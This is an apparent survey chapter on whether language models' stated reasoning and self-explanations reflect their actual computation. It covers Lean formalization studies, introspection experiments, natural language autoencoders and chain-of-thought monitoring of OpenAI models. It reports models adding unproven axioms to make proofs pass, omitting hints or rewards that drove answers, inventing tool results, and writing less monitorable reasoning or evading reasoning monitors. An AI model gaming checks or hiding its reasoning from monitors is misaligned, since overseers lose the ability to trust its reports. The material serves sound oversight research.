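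Mistranslation remains a problem for current models. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean checks that a proof follows from the stated axioms, but it doesn't check that those axioms match the English. A model could therefore "prove" anything by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

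When a model wrote the translation and proof together, this was rare. Both models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. This became more common when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the model not to change its translation in the second. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, usually the conclusion itself, and mostly after earlier proof attempts had failed. A program can catch these additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but some of its translations were already wrong.

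One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise connects the two. GPT-5 kept them distinct, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after writing in its chain of thought that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and a language model used as a judge did not detect the mistranslation.

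The study is small, and most wrong answers in the single-stage runs came from faithful translations. But it shows that splitting a task into stages can move the unfaithful step to a place nobody checks.

Other recent systems try to make translation more reliable. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) combines several kinds of solver. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) loosens the logical constraints when a translation is faulty or doesn't produce a unique answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes an older approach, which is to translate the question several times and take the most common answer. Voting removes random errors but not errors the model makes every time. None of these methods shows why the model chose a particular translation.

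A reader who wants to know whether 280 minutes is right can check the three-line program against the question without knowing how the model came up with it. The program is a very good justification for the answer. But to find out whether something improper influenced the result, the reader has to look at how the model chose the program, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### AERA and NARS

Some systems reason with explicit structures throughout, so they also record how they chose their steps. Two of these are AERA and NARS, which Thórisson suggested for studying the explanation hypothesis. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis he supervised at Reykjavík University, examined how well the two systems could explain themselves.

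AERA stores its knowledge as many small models, each linking a cause to an effect. It predicts by matching the current situation to a cause and looking up the linked effect. It plans by working backwards from a goal. In Rörbeck's demonstration, AERA controls a simulated robot arm and has to move a sphere to position 15. It derives from this goal the subgoal of having the hand at position 0, where it can grab the sphere, and from that subgoal the command to move the hand by −25. A user can explain the command by following the same links from the command back to the goal. AERA also simulates several courses of action before choosing one, and the user can inspect these simulations.

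NARS stores statements such as "a gull is a swimmer", each with one number for how often it has held and another for how much evidence supports it. When asked what is a swimmer, it looks for a statement that fits and answers "gull". It can represent causes only as sequences of events, so if *E*₁ has regularly come before *E*₂, it answers *E*₁ when asked what leads to *E*₂. That isn't always an explanation, since a falling barometer regularly comes before a storm without causing it.

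Rörbeck concludes that both systems are promising and that AERA is better suited to causal explanation. He bases this on an analysis of their designs and the robot-arm demonstration, and doesn't measure how accurate or useful the explanations are. In the demonstration, a separate display program presented the links. Rörbeck says only that AERA could conceivably learn to explain itself if that were its goal.

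The case for these explanations therefore rests on AERA's design. It is a strong case for their faithfulness, because the links that a user follows are the ones AERA used to derive the command. The links can still be wrong about the world, since AERA learns its causal models from experience and may learn a false one.

Both systems need their input in a formal language. Someone has to translate an English question before NARS can process it, and if a language model does the translation, the process again includes an opaque choice.

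### What the guarantee costs

How a solver affects accuracy depends on what makes the task hard. If the hard part is carrying out a calculation, as on GSM8K, a solver makes the system both more accurate and more faithful. StrategyQA questions are hard mainly because the model has to recall the right facts, which a solver can't help with. Codex also made many syntax errors in the logic language it had to use for them. With GPT-4 as the translator, accuracy on StrategyQA fell to 54.0%, barely better than guessing yes or no.

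Better models have reduced some of these drawbacks. Kim and colleagues report that earlier models such as GPT-4 succeeded only 10–15% of the time when they wrote both the translation and the proof. On FOLIO, the larger of their two problem sets, GPT-5 produced Lean code that compiled in 98% of runs, and 85% of the resulting answers were correct. The range of suitable tasks is harder to extend. Translation can lose information that a problem depends on, and the solver's search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Selection-Inference also needs every relevant fact in its input.

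Wang regards systems like these as the strongest evidence for the text hypothesis, but as special cases, because their designers made the answer depend on the written steps. They prove that stated reasoning and computation can be one process during execution. This matters most for tasks that are almost entirely execution, such as long additions. In deciding whether to trust a loan applicant, most of the work is choosing which factors to count and how much weight to give them, and a solver would guarantee only the final sum.

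## Models' reports on their own internal states

A user can ask a model why it weighed a loan application as it did. The reply is a self-explanation, and it comes after the decision, so it can't be part of how the model decided.

Suppose a model has answered 1692 to 47 × 36 and a user asks how it got there. Writing the reply is a second computation, whose task is to continue a conversation about arithmetic, and its explanation may be accurate or inaccurate however the first computation worked. But the reply needn't be a guess based only on the text, because attention gives the model access to the hidden states from processing the question and answer. To find out whether the model uses those states, researchers have to vary them while keeping the text the same.

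Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as if it were the model's own reply. On the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern for "bread" to the hidden states before the inserted reply, the model described the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's account must have depended on the stored states. The second account was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

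A model can also use a stored result in its reply without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Circuit tracing showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, it drew on that stored answer more strongly than on the tool's result.

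### Self-prediction and privileged access

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. You can know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, and nobody else can know it that way. For language models, the question is whether a model's report about itself depends on internal states that observers can't access or on evidence available to anyone.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It seems to have inferred the temperature from the sentence, as any reader could.

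In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same facts. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second one did. The researchers concluded that the first model had information about itself that was not in the training facts.

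The second model may instead have done worse because models trained on different data behave differently, and one may be poor at imitating the other. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection and note that the earlier models needed special training. They asked models without this training to judge sentences, for example for grammaticality, and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements did not match its own probabilities any better than they matched those of other models. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

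Accurate self-prediction does not show that a model can explain how it reaches its answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model may simulate its own answer to the hypothetical question and report the result. It would then have access to the answer it would give, but not necessarily to the process that produces it.

They also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to the loan example. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common beliefs about what matters. But training may have stored the weights as facts that a model can recite without consulting the decision it has just made.

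In another kind of test, researchers label examples according to a model's hidden states and ask the model to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues re-examined a version with three possible labels, which reflected how a model's own knowledge fared against a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France. On one of two measures, Llama 3 70B had predicted 46% of the labels correctly and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier scored 50% and 57% using only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they had any access to their hidden states.

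### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's main experiment, first released in 2025, avoids this problem because what the model has to report is not in the text. Lindsey made a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the hidden state just before a model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average state for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the pattern to the model's hidden states during this prompt and the reply.

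A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from having already written the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection depth and strength. It and the other commercial Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

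Lindsey also checked whether the patterns just made the model more likely to answer "yes", and found that they did not on unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no". In another variant, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Most trials failed. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The inserted state clearly affected the text, but the model's report about that state was wrong. Even the successful reports often contained details that Lindsey could not verify, such as how "intense" a thought felt.

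The reports may come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In Lindsey's detection test, the model's state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so either the unusual state or the injection itself could explain a "yes". To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they injected nothing into its hidden states. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from obsession prompts.

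Detecting an anomaly would not explain how a model names the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't identify what was injected. Claude did somewhat better in Lindsey's experiments. In a separate test, Claude models could both report a concept injected while they read a sentence and copy the sentence correctly, at rates well above chance, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Lindsey's model because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

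They called for evidence about the mechanism behind such reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some. Its researchers kept the visible text fixed, altered hidden states at different positions, and asked the model which position had been altered. They also found internal components that affected whether the model reported a change and which position it named. This is good evidence that a hidden state can influence a report without passing through text. But reporting that a state has changed is much easier than explaining how a combination of many states produced 1692.

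### Training a model to explain its own hidden states

Most models get no training in describing their internal processes correctly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, supplied it, using existing interpretability methods to work out the right answers. They trained models to answer three types of question:

- What kind of input activates a given feature? If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
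- What happens to the output if a hidden state from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the corresponding one in "Paris is the capital of"?
- Would the answer change if part of the input, such as "Hint: B", were removed?

The last question is the one that the hint experiments pose, but here the model gets direct training on the correct reply.

The model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B, and its weights stayed fixed. The explainer, either a trained copy of that model or a different model, received the relevant feature or hidden state as if it were an input token. The table gives results for the first type of question, with all scores out of 100. The first column shows how closely the explanations matched reference descriptions. The other two show how well the explanations predicted where a pattern would be active, for types of pattern absent from the training data.

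| Explainer | New features | Whole hidden states | Differences between two hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, first taught to convert the target's states into its own format | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
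| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target's copy did better than a model almost nine times its size. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, and report a similar advantage on the other two types of question. But the close relative did just as well as the copy, and the larger model improved greatly once it had learned to convert the states. The advantage seems to come mostly from representing information in the same format, which gives useful access but isn't unique to the model itself.

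Training also changes the explainer's weights, so it is no longer quite the model it explains. Li and colleagues accept this because they would rather explain an existing model than one altered to explain itself. Their method is further limited because it needs known answers to train on, which nobody has for most of what happens in a network.

### Translating hidden states into text

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces a hidden state *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The score is

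fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) / (average squared distance from *h* to the mean state)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Copies of the model produced nonsense when training started from scratch, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the preceding text and trained both parts on those summaries. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on reconstruction raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8, with texts under 500 tokens. A penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style helped keep the texts readable.

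The researchers tested some of the explanations by editing them. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's explanation for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. The next line then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

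In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steering the model in the same way made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence than the couplet, because the edit did not contain the output it produced.

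Many of the verbalizer's statements are false. For a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Its statements were more often right when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

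The verbalizer might also be guessing the surrounding text and writing about that, without using anything else in the hidden state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that counts against this. Researchers trained three versions of each of four base models, each version to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). At 14% to 27% of positions, the verbalizer's explanation contained the word that the version was concealing. The three versions received the same text, so the difference must have come from the hidden states.

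### Rebuilding a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the right state. They imagine an explanation that combines a list of the words that activate the state, such as "sorry", with a claim that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the state. If the claim were missing or false, the reconstruction score might hardly change, because it measures how close the reconstructed numbers are to the originals, not whether a sentence is true.

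Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a version of this. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *s* any one-to-one rule that replaces each text with another. If the verbalizer applies *s* to its output and the reconstructor reverses it first, the result is

*R*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

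The reconstruction is the same, so the score is too. If *s* swaps "rewarded" and "penalized", the text will mislead every reader about rewards without changing the score. Such an exact swap is unlikely because training starts from ordinary English, but the proof means that even the highest score can't guarantee that the text is true.

Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that began training with implausible explanations scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. Judges found only 0.7% of its statements plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard version's, which is also very low.

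Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the explanations. A language model judge had to pick out a true account of a conversation from eight others that each had one or two false details. A score of 0% meant that the evidence didn't help, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. With the autoencoder's explanations, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The explanations were much better at showing which of several conversations a state came from. Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this pattern.

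Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means, such as steering or searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld think this approach fails where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record to check against when a model hides an objective or suspects that it is being tested. They also worry that readers of Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), may treat the output as testimony, because the announcement describes the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

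Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closest to a reply a month later in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which tested explanations in cases where the right answer was known. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge a book's date, a blogger's age, or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given a few explanations of its own hidden states than when given the original text. The states evidently held information that the model did not report when asked directly. In another case, the model invented a result after a tool failed, and some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records".

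Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for statements that a judge could confirm from the text, and penalized it for false ones. This made its checkable statements considerably more accurate. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague, so they used them only in a short final phase.

These results show that the texts can carry true and useful information, which answers part of the objection. But they also support Šekrst and Geld's main point. On two of the tests, performance rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the state. A judge can also reward true statements about the text far more easily than true statements about what a hidden state does.

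### How complete an explanation could be

Even a perfectly honest and well-informed explainer would face a limit of space. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits on average. A hidden state of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each occupies 80,000 bits. A full transcript of that one state would therefore take

80,000 / 17.6 ≈ 4,500 tokens

A 60-layer network produces 60 such states at every token, so a transcript for a single token would need about 270,000 tokens. Each of those would add 60 more states to report, so the model could never finish. The transcript would also be unreadable, because a token carries 17.6 bits only if every possible token is equally likely. In ordinary English, a word that a reader could predict with probability 0.44 carries only 1.2 bits.

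But storage size greatly overstates how much there is to explain. Some of the 80,000 bits record the last digits of numbers, and an explanation can omit them if rounding them leaves the output unchanged. The state also contains no more information than the text and the weights that produced it. A 20-token prompt would carry at most 352 bits, and anyone with the weights could use it to recompute the state exactly. In that sense, the prompt completely describes the state without explaining it.

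Natural language autoencoders give a rough idea of how far a state can be compressed. In this example, 500 tokens carry at most 8,800 bits, or 11% of the storage size, but texts of that length recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in Claude's states. The reconstructor adds a lot of information that isn't in the text, as a reader does. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, because a small difference in a state may decide the answer while a large one may not affect it.

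A useful explanation therefore has to leave out some details, and which ones it should keep depends on the question. Researchers can test the statement "I added 1410 and 282" by editing the text. "I got 282 by carrying a 4" describes a finer level of detail. To test it, they would have to find the carry in the hidden states, change it to 5 and see whether the model wrote 292. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so the same explanation can be faithful at one level and false at another. Šekrst and Geld propose crediting an explanation in proportion to how many such predictions come true, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree within a level as well.

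Being free to choose the level of description also makes it easy to mislead. "I weighed the applicant's debt against their credit history" may be true even if the applicant's religion determined the decision. Whoever relies on the explanation should therefore decide what it must include, such as every factor that would have reversed the decision had it been different.

Such a requirement need not take much space, because whether a hint changed an answer is a single yes or no, or one bit. In Denamganaï's experiments, a simple probe could read this bit from the hidden states of both models, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, even though they had hundreds of tokens to spare. Bazzani and Mossing also found that neither longer training nor a better design helped explanations reveal a hint's influence. They suggested that the hidden states may contain little information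 about what the model would otherwise have done. They studied a different model, so both findings may be right.

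## Observations of deployed reasoning models

Nobody can trace a commercial model's hidden states through all the work it does, so developers test whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model did. They call this monitorability, and it differs from faithfulness. METR's detector identified models that had used a clue even when their reasoning never mentioned it, so a chain of thought can omit a cause and still contain enough evidence to infer it.

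### What a monitor can infer from a chain of thought

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of this kind, covering 24 task environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what it did. The tests fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. They build on the academic hint experiments.
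- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests use a property of the result that researchers can measure, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

Process tests come closest to measuring whether the text describes the computation. But they depend on the experts having listed every method the model could use, and the small network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply used a different method from the one in its training examples.

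Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the paper behind these tests, scores the results with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of the cases where a hint mattered and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

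OpenAI found that most reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output. But monitors did very poorly on Scruples, a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is agreeing with a user to please them.

OpenAI also found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Anthropic compared individual chains from the same model, while OpenAI increased the amount of reasoning a model did on every task. A longer chain is more likely to include something revealing, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that any given sentence in a longer chain is more accurate.

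Model size matters too. OpenAI trained a series of models with pretraining budgets that spanned a factor of 100. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to the performance of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the argument from limited serial computation, since a larger network can do more before it has to write anything. (OpenAI trained each size only once, and one of the models didn't fit the trend.)

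In another experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor, but mostly because the model wrote a new chain of thought before replying. The monitor improved less when it got only the reply, so the self-explanation that a user would read was less informative than the reasoning before it.

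### What people outside the company can read

Users of many products see only a summary of the chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. A company that shows the text to customers has a reason to train it to look good. Pachocki says a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their models on it.

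Hiding a model's reasoning text makes it harder for outsiders to check how the model reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found up to 80% of the reasoning summaries missing during long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days of access to Astra's chains of thought but no access to those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't compare the two. Most of what is known about these models' reasoning therefore comes from OpenAI or from testers using the access it gave them.

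### Shorter chains of thought in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was less informative than Sol's. OpenAI compared the two models on Guan and colleagues' tests, without encouraging either to hide anything. Sol monitored both models and saw the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or all of these.

When the monitor could see only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths. It did better on Astra when it could see only the actions, but generally worse when it could see everything.

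Astra scored lower than Sol mainly because it wrote less. Its chains of thought often left out the evidence a monitor would need, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, most of the gap disappeared at the longer lengths. But users choose a level of reasoning effort, not a length, and at medium effort Astra wrote substantially less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

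An empty chain of thought makes no claim about how the model reached its answer, so it isn't unfaithful. It also can't be part of the computation, so if Astra does a task correctly without writing anything first, its hidden states must have carried whatever reasoning the task needed.

In two environments, unlike the others, the gap remained even between long chains of thought. Patient Opinion consists of health questions with a patient's opinion as the planted influence, and the other environment concerns destructive actions. In both, the planted change shifted the overall mix of Astra's answers, but in the text Astra gave what looked like an independent reason for each answer.

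Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 40 of 100 runs when it isn't given the patient's opinion and in 60 of 100 when it is. About 20 of those 60 recommendations depend on the opinion, but nobody can tell which 20. If all 60 chains of thought cite only medical reasons, each looks fine by itself, although about a third leave out an opinion that changed the recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions posed the same problem.

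Astra's final answers on the Patient Opinion questions mentioned the planted influence more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose chains of thought mentioned hints far more often than their answers did. A model's private reasoning evidently does not always disclose more than its answer.

Astra's wording also made a small difference. In one environment, the model faces a coding task it can't complete honestly. Sol's reasoning described a workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's tended to describe it as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't consider this evidence of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning. AISI separately found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, but was still generally understandable.

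Some of the scores reflect the tests more than the models. One environment checks whether the model gets a user's consent before acting. In most of the monitor's apparent failures on Astra in this environment, the monitor and the grader differed on what needed consent, or the user had agreed in a message the monitor had no access to.

The change also affects how to read OpenAI's estimate of Astra's behaviour in real work. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, so some of the drop could come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because serious misbehaviour often shows in the actions too, and Astra also behaved better in tests that didn't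 depend on its reasoning.

Astra can control how it writes its reasoning far better than its predecessors could. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions such as avoiding certain words 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

Its successor doesn't seem to have reversed the trend. According to the November system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

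### Tasks done without writing anything

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. On competition mathematics problems, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, almost nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

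*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate estimate from 37 varied tests, most of which require a single-token answer. Astra was so accurate on ten of them that the usual calculation did not work. When applied to only the 31 short-answer tests, it gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

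The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes, with a margin of error from under one minute to about an hour. It depends heavily on invented data, so it is weak evidence for a precise number. The models' accuracy on individual tests is more informative.

| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of links from one item to another | 63% | 100% |
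| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the researchers used a new prompt that helped it answer immediately, but the gains on the first three tests are probably too large for the prompt to explain. The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen show that Astra still can't solve every kind of problem by answering immediately.

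In the first row, Astra followed chains of up to ten links perfectly without writing any of them down. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave the much smaller Qwen3-4B a similar task with up to six links, its answers depended on most of the names it had written along the way. The same steps can therefore be part of the computation in one model and unnecessary in another, so a causal test on an older or smaller model is weak evidence about a newer one.

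*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports similar results from a less systematic set of questions that require several facts in sequence. Astra did well on some questions that Sol did badly on, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens. Astra may have skipped steps in reaching some of the answers, but the post calls this unlikely for most of them.

Filler text also helps Astra on competition mathematics. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem, Astra's accuracy rose by 12.4 points. As in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, the model seems to use the extra hidden states to work on the problem. But short filler lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers.

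All of this is consistent with the limit on serial computation, because a network that can recall many relevant facts at once may need only a few dependent steps to solve a problem that takes a person half an hour.

OpenAI says it has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. Astra can still answer with almost no written reasoning, because it can leave its chain of thought nearly empty even when reasoning is on. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. This is an easy case because answering only requires recalling a fact, but the chain of thought plainly wasn't the process that produced the answer.

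### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, which reuses its layers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The worry is that a network with enough loops could carry out long chains of reasoning that never appear in its text.

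Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his reply that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The post guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. If Pachocki is right about the depth, the loops matter less than the word "recurrent" suggests, because there is no obvious reason why a looped network should be harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth.

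Greenblatt replied that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI currently keeps low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let the model use more loops well, and whether the design makes it natural to build much deeper models later.

Published research gives mixed evidence on how far the number of loops could be increased. Geiping and colleagues trained their looped model with an average of 32 loops per token, and it could use 64 when answering. Later, larger looped models have used fewer loops, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. More loops may be a poor use of computing power at that scale. Nobody has published a test on a model as large as Astra.

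A factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Earlier experiments on open-weight models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double a model's time horizon without written reasoning. On that estimate, doubling the depth would allow

log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6 doublings, or a time horizon about six times as long

That is fairly close to the increase AISI measured, perhaps by coincidence. The post presents the figure of 1.3 as uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

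Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much depth changed between Sol and Astra, where the sudden change occurred. Taken literally, his statement is consistent with Sol being half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, a fourfold difference. If Astra's loops share storage in the way Geiping and colleagues proposed, its opaque serial depth could grow with every token it writes. His statement rules this out only if he counted paths across tokens rather than depth for a single token, and he did not explain how he counted.

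Researchers disagree about how much serial depth a model can have and still rely mainly on text for its reasoning. Fabien Roger proposed that a model meets this standard if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. A forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so the model could loop 250 times and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving considers the limit far too permissive. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, he concluded that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Astra's results support Irving's view if Pachocki is right about the model's depth, because it can already do a good deal of reasoning without text while staying far below Roger's limit.

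OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The architecture could still have affected monitorability in other ways. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. Both findings could be true of Astra, with the architecture reducing its need to write out its reasoning and the training increasing its control over what it writes.

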